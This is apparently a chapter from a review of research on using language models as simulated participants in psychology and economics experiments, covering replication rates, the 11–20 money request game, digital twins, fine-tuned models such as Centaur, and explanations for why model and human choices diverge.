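A comparison based on a single effect depends heavily on which effect the researcher chooses. The human result may be uncertain, as with honesty under time pressure, or so well known that it appears in the model's training data. Some researchers have therefore run dozens or hundreds of published experiments on models and counted how often the human results reappear. Others have tested whether models can match particular people or the spread of answers in a whole population.

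### Counting replications

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, took their experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 psychological findings with large samples of people. They could therefore compare the model's results with two human results, the original and the replication. They dropped 14 studies that needed pictures, handwriting or other things a text model couldn't handle, and ran the rest about 1,000 times each on an early version of GPT-3.5.

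In six of the 14 studies that Park and colleagues ran, the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99 percent of runs, which made the planned analysis impossible. One of these studies offered a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, either for certain or with a 1 percent chance. The model chose the kiss in all 1,040 runs. In another, the model placed itself at the most conservative end of a political scale in 1,026 of 1,030 runs, so there were no liberals to compare with the conservatives. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model seemed to treat matters of taste and opinion as if they had a right answer.

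GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the other eight original findings, only one fewer than the new sample of people in Many Labs 2. It matched people less closely on effect sizes. The table shows six of these in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| Claimed effect | Original study | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think their own choice about a traffic ticket is common | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
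| An expensive item of a cheap kind seems a more generous gift than a cheap item of an expensive kind | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| Students expect the teacher to call on them if they haven't prepared | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
| A parent with extreme traits is more likely both to win custody and to be denied it | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |
| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reading about order in nature makes people keener to pursue goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

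GPT-3.5's $d$ of 9.25 for gifts could reflect less varied ratings rather than a reaction twelve times as strong as people's. If its ratings had shifted as far as people's but varied only a twelfth as much, $d$ would still be about 9.25.

The count of successes is also a poor summary. The study counted the "consumers" result as a failure because its margin of error just included zero, although the effect of 0.11 was almost exactly what Many Labs 2 found. It counted the custody result as a success because it matched the original study, although the much larger replication had found the opposite effect.

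### Hundreds of effects

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) is a larger study. Its first version, titled *Can AI replace human subjects?*, covered 154 experiments from leading journals, with 618 main effects and 138 interactions. For example, a main effect might be that an apology makes customers more forgiving on average, and an interaction that it works for small mistakes but not for large ones. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects and 47 percent of the interactions, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*.

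A later version covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives the replication rates as 73 to 81 percent for main effects and 46 to 63 percent for interactions. It also reports that simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and that models produced significant results where the original studies had found none.

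These extra effects matter because a replication rate for significant findings doesn't fall when a model finds effects everywhere. Suppose that 80 of 100 hypotheses held up in the original experiments. A program that confirmed all 100 would replicate all 80 successes but couldn't tell good hypotheses from bad ones. Some of the extra effects may be real, since a small human study can easily miss a weak effect. But low variation in the model's answers also produces them, by making trivial differences statistically significant.

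*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 133 findings about the effects of media and also found that interactions were harder to reproduce. Its simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 percent), but only 6 of 22 interactions (27 percent). Replications with people also fail more often for interactions than for main effects, partly because interactions take larger samples to detect. Some of the 16 interactions that were not reproduced may therefore have been false positives in the original human studies.

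Larger models have generally done better at this kind of test. In the nine business experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran, the smallest Qwen model reproduced three results and the largest reproduced seven. This could mean that larger models represent human behaviour better, or that they have memorised more of the literature. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials of seven classic psychological designs, in which some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A one-sentence persona description could also erase, weaken or reverse an effect.

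### Ranking effects and measuring them

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report the strongest result for average effects in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and more than 105,000 participants. They then had GPT-4 simulate the participants and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters.

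A high correlation means that GPT-4 put the effects in nearly the right order, but its estimates could still be the wrong size. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the version published in *Nature* that GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

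A researcher could halve the predictions, but would need human data to know that two is the right divisor. The predictions are still useful for deciding which of several messages to test on people. Bickley also reports that averaging them with human forecasts gave more accurate results than either source alone.

### The 11–20 money request game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) looked for a simple experiment that models were unlikely to have memorised, and chose a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

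The obvious request is 20, which guarantees the most money and which economists call level 0. A level-1 player expects the other to request 20, so they request 19 and earn 39 shekels if they are right. A level-2 player expects 19, requests 18 and earns 38 if that guess is right, and so on down to 11. Thinking more than one level further than the opponent earns less, because someone who requests 17 when the other player requests 20 gets only 17.

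No single request is safe if the other player can predict it. In the game-theoretic solution, the Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, with probabilities that make every request they use worth the same 20 shekels on average. If $p_{x+1}$ is the probability that the other player requests one shekel more than $x$, then

$$x+20\,p_{x+1}=20$$

For $x = 19$ this gives $p_{20} = 0.05$. The same calculation gives probabilities of 0.10 for 19, 0.15 for 18, 0.20 for 17 and 0.25 for 16, which leaves 0.25 for 15. Nobody requests less than 15, because a request of 14 would be worth only $14 + 20 \times 0.25 = 19$.

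The most common request among Arad and Rubinstein's 108 participants was 17, or level 3. In early 2024 Gao and colleagues gave the game to eight models, 1,000 times each. GPT-4 and most of the others nearly always requested 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range and varied more than people's did. Every model's distribution of requests differed significantly from the human distribution, and newer and larger models weren't consistently closer to human behavior.

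A model may request 20 for reasons other than shallow reasoning. When Gao and colleagues asked for explanations, Claude 3 Opus justified its high requests as fairer to the other player. Both Claude 3 models sometimes reversed the rule, awarding the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel *more*. If these explanations are even partly right, the levels used to describe human reasoning don't describe how the models chose their requests.

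The models also responded differently from people when the rules changed. In one variant, a player who requests 20 also gets the bonus if the other requests 11, which makes 20 more attractive. People respond by choosing 19 more often. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers, and GPT-3.5 moved to 12, a request few people make. In another variant, a player gives up the same amount for any request below 20, whatever the other player does. People hardly change their answers, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed theirs markedly.

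Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recite the instructions for the 11–20 game and for the beauty contest, a much better-known game that also measures levels of reasoning. The models recited the beauty contest instructions correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time, but almost never did so for the 11–20 game. In earlier studies, models had reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Memory is a plausible reason for the contrast with their play in the 11–20 game, although a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The models of late 2026 are far more capable and could have been trained on descriptions of both games, so they may well play differently.

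### What training on human data changed

Several attempts to make the models play more like people failed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and assigning personas based on 143 American participants mostly had little effect. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models copied them, whether the samples were common or rare among people. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the original paper brought their answers closer to the human distribution, but they still differed significantly from it.

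The one success came from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on selected examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the original participants' choices and reasons, and its answers became statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But the model was tested against the same answers it was trained on, so the result shows that it could reproduce a human distribution it had already seen, but not whether it could predict one for a new game.

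Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried fine-tuning on a far larger scale. They built Centaur by training a Llama 3.1 model on 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing cognitive models did, and it still predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure. The result, published in *Nature* in 2025, is the best evidence that a language model can learn to predict human behaviour broadly.

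Centaur also captured some of the differences between people. In the two-step task, a player's first choice usually leads to one of two second-stage options but occasionally to the other, and the second stage may give a reward. Some people repeat whichever first choice came before a reward. Others plan, so if they reach a reward by a rare route, they switch to the first choice more likely to lead back to it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) confirms that Centaur's simulated players formed the same two clusters as people, with a similar share in between.

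Centaur was less successful at predicting individual choices in that task. Its average error, measured as a negative log-likelihood, was 0.51, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about $e^{-0.51} \approx 0.60$, compared with 0.50 for guessing between two options. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable for any model, since people don't always make the same choice twice.

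Critics mostly object to the claim that Centaur is a model of human *cognition*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning in the two-step task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. These objections concern how Centaur produces choices, so someone who only wants to forecast choices could accept them and still use it.

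Gao and colleagues' result is more of a problem for that person. When they gave Centaur the 11–20 game, its requests varied widely but not in the same proportions as people's. One game can't outweigh 160 experiments, but it shows that a model can do well on a broad collection of human data and still get the distribution wrong in a short, simple game outside that collection.

### Copies of particular people

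A *digital twin* is a model that is given information about one real person and answers in that person's place. Twins should restore the missing variation, because each one is based on a different person. In the September Science News article *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reported on the largest test so far.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers created a digital twin of each person by putting that person's answers in a model's prompt. They then gave the people and their twins 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from sharing misinformation to applying for a job.

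They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is $1 - 1/6 \approx 0.83$. They also calculated the correlation between people and twins on each outcome, which shows whether people who scored high had twins that also scored high.

| What produced the answer | Accuracy | Average correlation |
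|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 75 percent is only 12 points higher than random numbers would score. Always choosing the midpoint would also score 75 percent if people's answers were spread evenly across the scale. Giving a twin hundreds of extra answers on top of the demographic facts added almost nothing to its accuracy. It did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people.

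A measure that Liang describes, called completeness, puts such scores in context. It is the share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline that a model achieves:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

The twins' error, 1 minus their accuracy, is 0.252. An earlier study of the same group of people, which used different questions, implies that they repeat their own answers with an accuracy of about 0.82, so 0.18 is a rough guess at the best achievable error. The twins' completeness is then about 62 percent with random numbers as the baseline and about 16 percent with the impersonal model as the baseline. The lower figure is the relevant one for deciding whether personal data is worth collecting.

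The twins weren't much better at estimating averages. On a typical outcome, their average was 0.352 standard deviations from the human average. The average of $n$ randomly chosen people is typically off from the population average by $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which is about 0.352 when $n$ is 8. So the twins together estimated the average answer about as well as a survey of eight people would.

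Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers still varied too little, relied on stereotypes, and were too rational. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, reports that the twins copied irrational human behaviour only when they cited classic studies from their training data. If that is right, a twin's apparent biases may come from those studies rather than from the person it represents.

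Stereotyping can make groups look too different from one another and people within each group look too alike. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the Pew Research Center's simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Suppose 60 percent of one party and 40 percent of another party of equal size support a policy. A simulation that puts these figures at 95 and 5 percent gets total support right but shows a mild disagreement as a near-complete split.

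### Models that give probabilities

Some of the missing variation may come from asking a model for a single answer. Decision models such as Jev instead return a probability for every option. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, by Maxime Saxena, Fabio Caccioli and Maria del Rio-Chanona, compared ten decision models with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. It used a spending survey, five economic games and a hiring experiment.

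The survey asked American households what they would do if their income rose or fell by 10 percent. Each model answered as 1,000 households, based on descriptions of traits such as age, income and education. Saxena and colleagues measured how far the models' answers differed from people's using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Giving all seven answers equal shares would have scored 0.66. The four leading decision models did clearly better, at about 0.24 to 0.43. Gemini 4 Argon and GLM Flash, the best language models, scored about 0.55, and the other language models did much worse than equal shares.

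The games are weaker evidence. The leading decision models beat the language models on spread, but so does choosing at random. Saxena and colleagues divided the possible answers into ten ranges and compared each model with a random player that chose evenly among them. By their figures, the random player was closer to people than every language model, by between 8 and 18 percent of the scale. The best decision model beat the random player by only 2.4 percent of the scale, and in three of eight set-ups the decision models did worse than the random player. Human answers to some of these games are so widely spread that choosing at random is hard to beat.

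In Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais's hiring experiment, real applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with different conditions, such as working from home. As the pay gap between the jobs widened, the share of applicants choosing the better-paid one rose gradually. The decision models reproduced this rise, while the language models tended to switch all at once. The best decision model's curve differed from the human curve by an average of $1.14 an hour, and the best language model's by $1.55.

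These figures overstate how closely both kinds of model match the applicants, because Saxena and colleagues removed inattentive choices before comparing the curves. Between 25 and 30 percent of the applicants seemed to choose without paying attention, while the models showed almost no such inattention. Any prediction of how many applicants would actually tick each box would need to include the inattentive choices.

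It is also unclear what a decision model's probabilities represent. If the model gives the home-working job 60 percent, it might be predicting that 60 percent of applicants would take the job, or the figure might only reflect uncertainty about which job is better. The two can coincide, since people will also be divided over jobs that are hard to choose between. They differ when people disagree but are each sure of their own answer.

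### Why the right average can give the wrong prediction

Suppose half of a shop's customers would pay at most $5 for a mug and the other half at most $15. A language model simulates 100 customers who would each pay at most $10, so it gets the average right. The shop then considers an advertisement that would make every customer value the mug $1 more. The model predicts this effect correctly too, because its simulated customers would then value the mug at $11.

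The shop charges $10.50. The same half of the real customers buy the mug before and after the advertisement, because the others still value it at only $6. In the simulation, nobody buys it before the advertisement and everybody buys it afterwards. The model would look excellent in a study of treatment effects, but a shop that paid for the advertisement because of the simulation would lose money. The language models' sudden switches in the hiring experiment are a version of the same error.

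The error can be worse when people respond to each other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much collective behaviour can depend on the spread of individual thresholds. Suppose a bank has 100 customers. One will withdraw their savings whatever happens, a second will do so once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. The first withdrawal sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and this continues until all 100 customers have withdrawn their savings.

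Customers of this bank wait, on average, for 49.5 others to withdraw before they do. If a simulation gives all 100 customers that threshold, nobody withdraws first and the bank is safe.

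## Why do models and people diverge?

The bank simulation fails because its customers are too alike, but that doesn't explain why a model makes them so similar, or why many models give away half their money when people give about 28 percent. Researchers have suggested that a model may recall the published experiment, fill in details that the prompt leaves out, follow habits from post-training, or treat imaginary money differently from how people treat real money. More than one of these causes may contribute to the same result. Experiments can still separate them, because for each cause, a different change to the prompt, the model or the human comparison should alter the gap.

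### Recalling the experiment

If contamination explains a model's answer, the answer should change when researchers disguise the experiment but keep its structure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* compared textbook versions of classic tasks with versions that kept the structure but used invented content. One effect appeared whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Another appeared only when the prompt named it, but was stronger with the invented content. The model had no remembered result to repeat for an invented story, so it may instead have used the name as a cue for what kind of behaviour to act out.

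Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. In the ordinary version, Player A offers Player B a share $p$ of a pot and keeps the whole pot if Player B refuses. In the disguised version, a trader offers an institutional buyer a $100,000 position at a discount of $p$, and gets the full $100,000 if the buyer refuses. Player A and the trader both earn the most by offering nothing. Most of the open-weight models tested favoured offers near half in the ordinary game, but the disguise moved offers towards zero. Every currency offer from the two Llama 4 models fell to zero.

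The models' written reasons for the ordinary game often mentioned published research. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40 percent by citing "insights in game theory where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". It seems to have applied findings from the ultimatum game, where acceptance matters, to a game in which a refusal costs Player A nothing.

However, the disguise changed more than the game's familiarity. An institutional buyer is a less sympathetic recipient than another player, and Cook and colleagues chose scenarios with more social distance, which is known to reduce giving in people. Few people would offer a discount to a bank they expected to pay full price. Without a human group playing the currency version, we can't tell whether the fall in offers reflects contamination or a reaction people would share.

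Contamination also doesn't predict which way a model will depart from people. The literature on the dictator game contains both the theoretical answer, which is to give nothing, and the human results. Gemma 3 always offered nothing in the ordinary game, and it cited the literature too. Recognizing the game can't by itself explain why Llama 4 Scout offered about 45 percent as Player A but recommended about 1 percent when advising Player A, since both prompts described the same game.

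A less drastic test is to change only the numbers. Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot barely affected the share that models offered. A remembered rule such as "offer half" would produce this result, but so would a stable dislike of inequality. New numbers are more informative for problems with a right answer. GPT-4 solved nearly all of the new bat-and-ball problems that Hagendorff and colleagues wrote, so it can't have been reciting the original answer.

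### Details the prompt leaves out

A model may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this with 40 grocery products. They set eleven prices for each product, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times at each price whether it would buy. About 1,000 Americans answered the same kind of question. As prices rose, people bought less, while the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell.

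To see what the model was assuming, Gui and Toubia had it fill in blanks about the shopping trip. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible in ordinary life, where a high price often means the shop is expensive. But in an experiment the researcher picks the price at random, so today's price is unrelated to what a customer paid last month.

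The prompt therefore has two readings, which statisticians write as

$$P(\text{buy}\mid \text{price}=d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{buy}\mid do(\text{price}=d))$$

The expression on the left is the chance that a customer buys in situations where the price happens to be $d$. The expression on the right is the chance that the same customer buys if someone sets the price to $d$ and changes nothing else. These probabilities differ, so no model can get both right from the same prompt. Gui and Toubia conclude that better models won't remove the problem. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because a better model might at least infer which one the researcher intended.

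Adding missing details to the prompt, such as the simulated customers' demographic traits, helped. But a prompt can also force a model to consider details that people mostly ignore. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more. In another test, they increased the number of traits describing each customer from 14 to 30, and the model's error fell at first and then rose.

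Their preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. The revised prompt explained that the price was drawn at random, gave the range and said that the customer saw only one price. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, including reasoning models, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Always predicting 50 percent would have been more accurate than the model was with the original prompt, since that prediction can never be off by more than 0.5.

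Fine-tuning on the human answers lowered the error much more, to 0.134 for products the model had not seen in training. Explaining the design during both training and testing lowered it further, to 0.113. The explanation may not account for all of the improvement without fine-tuning, because the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour.

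Explaining the experiment's design to the model conflicts with the usual protection against contamination, which is to disguise the experiment. An explanation removes ambiguity but makes a famous experiment easier to recognise, while a disguise adds new details for the model to interpret. Explaining the design seems safe for a survey about grocery prices, because the model has little to recall. For the disease problem, it could amount to giving the model the answer. This approach also makes sense only when the model is standing in for people, because a researcher who wants to know what the model itself would do can't tell it to predict a customer instead.

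### Before and after post-training

If post-training causes a divergence, the *base model*, the version from before post-training, should behave more like people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained counterparts. They showed each model the history of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and read the probabilities it gave to options such as "accept" and "reject". The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won. The table shows the wins, leaving out pairs in which neither model did well or either one often failed to name an option.

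| Human decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Ten-round prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people better in repeated games, while post-trained models did better in lotteries and games played once. The same reversal happened within a bargaining game, where the post-trained model predicted people better in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round but only 4 of 86 from the second round on.

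Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models what people approve of, while the base model has learned more of what people do. After several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, which human raters would be unlikely to reward in an assistant. In a game played once, people have no history to react to and come closer to the standard theory. Human choices in those games correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62, while post-trained models averaged 0.41 and base models 0.28.

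Base models still won about five times as often in repeated games when base and post-trained models received identical text, so the prompt format doesn't explain the difference. General damage from post-training doesn't explain it either, because damaged models should have lost everywhere. But the number of wins doesn't show the size of the advantage. Among the largest models, the typical advantage in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and only 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game. Qwen models also account for 97 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, so the evidence is less independent than the count suggests. And a model can correlate well with people's decisions while getting the overall acceptance rate wrong.

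Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of instructions with example answers. They repeated the training with three random seeds and scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases, including framing and loss aversion. The scores grouped mainly by base model, whereas models trained on the same instructions should have had similar scores if the instructions had created the biases.

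One of the biases was the certainty effect, people's extra preference for certain outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original fine-tuning raised T5's score from 0.09 to 0.17 but lowered OLMo's from zero to −0.13, the opposite of the human bias. Swapping the instructions mostly didn't change these directions. So fine-tuning changed the bias, but the direction depended on the base model.

The grouping was fairly loose. On a measure of how well models fit their groups, where 1 is a perfect fit, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028. The two base models differ in both architecture and training text, so either could be responsible. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing.

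The two studies are compatible. Shapira and colleagues asked what post-training changes, whereas Itzhak and colleagues asked whether the base model or the instructions better explain the differences between fine-tuned models. They also trained models differently, since Itzhak and colleagues used only example answers and no human ratings. Neither study included a dictator game, so it remains untested whether post-training makes models split money equally. Running the game on base models would test this directly. If post-training is responsible, base models should keep all the money more often than post-trained models do.

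### Imaginary money

A model that gives away $50 in a prompt loses nothing. If this explains its generosity, people who play for imaginary money should behave more like models, and promising a model larger rewards should change its answers little.

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether promises and threats improve models' answers. Five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, answered 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Some prompts offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

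Neither offering the models tips nor threatening them had a meaningful overall effect. The largest improvement, about 10 percentage points on the engineering questions, came from a story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment, and only in Gemini 2.0 Flash. A prompt written as an email about shutting the model down lowered some scores because the models responded to the email instead of answering the question.

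Performance on individual questions changed by as much as 36 percentage points, but much of this could be chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 answers has a standard error of about 14 points. Across thousands of comparisons, some differences of 36 points would appear even if the prompts had no effect.

The test shows that offering imaginary money doesn't improve answers to hard questions. But economists also pay participants to give them a reason to reveal their preferences, which exam questions don't measure. A person who can't solve a physics problem won't solve it for $1,000, but may well give less to a stranger when the money is real. In an economic game, the amounts are also part of the question, so a model can respond to them without wanting money.

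Evidence from games is mixed. The size of the pot made no difference to how Cook and colleagues' models played, while larger sums lowered most models' offers in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game. Imaginary money also can't explain differences between models, because they all play for the same imaginary money, yet only some give nothing. The evidence lacks a comparison between people who play for real money and people who answer the model's prompt with nothing at stake.

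### Finding features linked to giving

All of these tests infer causes from the models' answers. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B as it played the dictator game with $100. With a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4 percent on average. It gave 49.1 percent when the system prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and 22.1 percent when "selfish" replaced "generous". The paper then looked for differences inside the model between the generous and selfish versions.

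Each layer of a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, in which many ideas overlap. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few *features* from a very large collection. Features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers because many of them respond to a recognisable idea, such as sadness or equal division.

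If $h$ is the model's list of numbers and $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, the feature's score is

$$A_i=\left(h_{\text{generous}}-h_{\text{selfish}}\right)\cdot d_i$$

A large positive score means the word "generous" moved the model strongly in that feature's direction. The researchers repeated the calculation with eight other pairs of prompts, which used different amounts of money or words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that were active in every pair and whose scores always had the same sign. From about 8.4 million features, they selected the 2,048 with the highest average scores, ignoring sign.

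### What happened when the features changed

A feature can differ between the two prompts without affecting the choice. To test whether the selected features affected it, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced those features' values with the ones recorded under the selfish prompt, then did the reverse. As expected, giving fell in the first case and rose in the second, although the text of each prompt stayed the same.

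They also sorted features into those more active on questions that needed several steps of reasoning and those more active on simpler judgements, such as whether a film review was positive. Setting the reasoning group to its selfish values lowered the share of generous gifts by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. The same change lowered it by 1.0 point for the other group and by 0.6 for a random set of the remaining features. The prompt allowed only a number as an answer, so features associated with reasoning affected the choice even though the model wrote no reasoning.

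Finally, the researchers combined the differences into a single direction, $f$, and added it to the model's internal numbers under a neutral prompt:

$$h'=h+s f$$

A positive $s$ moved gifts towards an equal split, and a negative one moved them towards zero. The same direction worked in other games. In a trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way to another player, who may return some of it. The model normally sent 16.4 percent, but it sent 43.2 percent when $s$ was 1 and 2.8 percent when $s$ was −1.

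This is stronger causal evidence than the map of honest and deceptive regions inside models, because the researchers changed specific features and measured the effect on choices. It also counts against the idea that Llama had memorised one answer for the dictator game, although the other games are famous too, so it may have memorised answers for them as well.

It is less clear that the features represent altruism. Every dictator prompt asked how much the *other* player should get, so the generous answer was always the larger number. The direction might partly represent "a larger share, up to about half". Adding the direction on three questions from the cognitive reflection test, to check for a general effect on numbers, hardly changed the answers. But those questions have right answers, which may be harder to shift than a choice about money.

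The ultimatum game gives another reason for doubt. Adding the "generous" direction raised the lowest offer that the model would accept as a responder. A generous responder would accept less. Fair-mindedness might raise the minimum, but so would a shift in the model's answers toward 50. Asking how much the model would *keep* would help, because generosity would lower that number.

The feature labels have a similar weakness. A feature counted as related to fairness if any of the ten words it promoted most was on a list that included "fair" and "equal", but also "half" and "50". A feature with this label might represent a concern for fairness or just the answer the model was about to give.

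Cook and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler method. Using only the currency trade, they calculated the difference inside a model between prompts that called it "rationally optimizing" and prompts that called it "fair and equitable". Adding this difference to a model playing the ordinary dictator game changed its offers considerably. Even Gemma 3, which normally gave nothing, moved towards an equal split when the added difference was large enough.

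Both experiments identify features inside the model that can change how much it gives, but neither shows where those features came from. They could have formed as the base model learned from stories about kind and selfish people, or post-training could have strengthened them. Measuring how active they are in the base model, or when the game is disguised, would connect the internal evidence to the explanations based on behaviour alone.

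### Do models skip the calculation?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a more general explanation. People have limited time, memory and attention, an idea economists call *bounded rationality*, so they rarely work out the best move in full. Models, in Teo's account, have read the worked solutions to well-known games and can retrieve them. This gives

$$y_{\text{human}}=y_{\text{textbook}}+\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad y_{\text{model}}=y_{\text{textbook}}$$

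where $y$ is a decision and $\delta$ is the human departure from the textbook solution. In an unfamiliar game, a model would have to calculate, and it would have its own departures, with a different pattern from the human ones.

The paper reports no new experiments, but it proposes four signs of a human $\delta$: it should depend on features of the situation, lean in a predictable direction, carry over from one round to the next, and persist when the wording changes. Teo also predicts that people will depart from the textbook prediction by at least half a standard deviation more when they face a named opponent than when they face an anonymous group.

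The account fits models that follow expected value in simple gambles, although training in mathematics explains those results at least as well. It fits the dictator game badly. The textbook solution there is to give nothing, so by Teo's equations a model's $\delta$ should be zero, but Llama 3.1 8B's $\delta$ is larger than the human one. Teo's own literature survey includes a result with the same problem. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people.

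Teo could reply that models sometimes retrieve published human results instead of textbook solutions, but then the explanation is ordinary contamination and no longer predicts that models will follow the textbook. People's limited ability to calculate is also an odd explanation for why they give money away, since anyone can see that keeping it all pays the most.

The evidence on post-training raises another difficulty for Teo's argument that predicting the next token can't produce the human departures. Base models have had only that kind of training, yet they predicted people's choices in repeated games better than post-trained models did. They seem to have learned some of the human $\delta$ from text, and post-training seems to have hidden it. Models also react to history. When Li and Shirado grouped GPT-4o with models that kept their points, it contributed less and less, which resembles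 the carry-over between rounds that Teo expects only from people.

Sensitivity to wording is the sign of retrieval that fits models best. Rewording a scenario without changing its numbers moved some models' framing gaps by tens of points, and a different system prompt can change how much a model gives. But retrieval isn't the only possible cause. A reworded prompt may also suggest different circumstances, as a different price did in Gui and Toubia's experiment. A researcher could test between these explanations by rewording the game while stating that nothing else has changed. If the answers still vary, missing context is a less likely cause.

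### What a gap can reveal about a model

A researcher who wants to know why Llama gives 46 percent could run the ordinary and disguised games with the base model, the post-trained model and a group of people, with nothing at stake for anyone. If people also give nearly half when the money is imaginary, stakes mainly explain the gap. If the post-trained model gives half but the base model's gifts vary as much as people's, post-training is the likely cause. If only the models change their gifts when the game is disguised, contamination becomes more plausible.

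Until someone runs such tests, a gap between a model and people doesn't show that they decide in different ways, because they may not have faced the same problem. For example, a person with real money and a model with imaginary money could choose differently even if they decided in the same way.

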